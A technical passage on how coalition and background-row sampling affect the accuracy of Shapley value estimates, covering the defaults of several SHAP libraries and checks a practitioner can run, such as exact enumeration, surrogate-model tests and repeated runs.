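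Coalitions and rows compete for the same budget, because the number of model runs is at least the product of the two, as *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) points out. Suppose a user with twenty features can afford about 200,000 runs, enough to evaluate 10,000 combinations of a random order and a background row. For one feature, let the variance of a contribution be 0.04 from the order, 0.01 from the row and 0.05 from their interaction. With m orders and b rows, the variance of the estimate is

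0.04/m + 0.01/b + 0.05/(mb).

| Design | True standard error | Standard error computed from the orders alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 orders, 10 rows | 0.032 | 0.007 |
| 200 orders, 50 rows | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| 100 orders, 100 rows | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 10 orders, 1,000 rows | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 10,000 orders, a new row for each | 0.003 | 0.003 |

In the first design, a program that treats its ten rows as fixed reports an error almost five times too small. Among the designs that reuse rows, 200 orders and 50 rows is the best split. Drawing a new row for each order is more than six times as accurate, and its standard error includes both sources of noise. Covert and Lee use the same idea for regression. They average v(∅) and v(N) over the background and pair every other coalition with one random draw from it.

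### Library defaults

The SHAP documentation gives KernelSHAP a default budget of 2,048 coalitions plus two per feature. For up to 11 features, this covers every coalition, so the values are exact for the chosen background. For 20 features, the budget is 2,088 coalitions, and the error can't be bounded from that number alone. With the same number of queries, the single-query recipe would guarantee a root-mean-square error of about 0.10 per feature.

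The software catalogue Tessl lists a default of 500 evaluations for SHAP's permutation method, with error bounds switched off. With twenty features, 500 evaluations cover about twelve feature orders and their reverses. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022) notes that SHAP's exact and tree explainers randomly pick 100 rows when the background dataset is larger than that, so "exact" describes only the calculation over coalitions.

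The KernelSHAP class in shapiq also solves a sampled regression, but the library's default sampling falls outside the proof for Leverage SHAP. The R package *kernelshap* uses 200 background rows and computes exact values for up to eight features. Beyond eight, it combines exact calculation with repeated batches of paired samples, following Covert and Lee. In that case it also returns standard errors and a convergence flag, according to ModelOriented's change log. The flag means that the estimates met the stopping rule, which is asymptotic.

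### Checks open to a practitioner

The simplest check is to evaluate every coalition instead of a sample. Twelve features have 4,096 coalitions, and a user with more columns can often combine related ones, such as the parts of an address, into a single player. Exact values for the groups do not show how credit divides within a group, and they still contain the background error. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) recommends reducing that error by using as many background rows as is practical, based on tests with one dataset and one neural network.

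A user can also test the estimator on a model whose Shapley values are known. For example, they can train boosted trees to imitate the black box, compute the trees' Shapley values with TreeSHAP on the same background data, and run the estimator on the trees with the intended query budget. Comparing the two sets of values exposes programming errors and gives a realistic idea of the estimator's accuracy. It can't reveal errors caused by interactions in the black box that the trees don't reproduce.

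Repeated runs show how much the estimates vary. The range of six independent runs contains the median of the estimator's distribution with a probability of at least 96.8 percent, but that median may differ from the Shapley value. In the model that needs all twenty features, an estimate from ten orders is 0 in 60 percent of runs, so the median is 0 while the true value is 0.05.

Runs that use the same background rows share the error those rows introduce, so the user has to redraw the rows as well as the coalitions. Hwang and colleagues found that the seed for KernelSHAP's coalitions had no effect when the program sampled only some of them, so it is worth confirming that each run uses new coalitions. Checking that the estimates add up to v(N) − v(∅) does not test their accuracy, because KernelSHAP and permutation sampling with a fixed background match that total however few queries they make.
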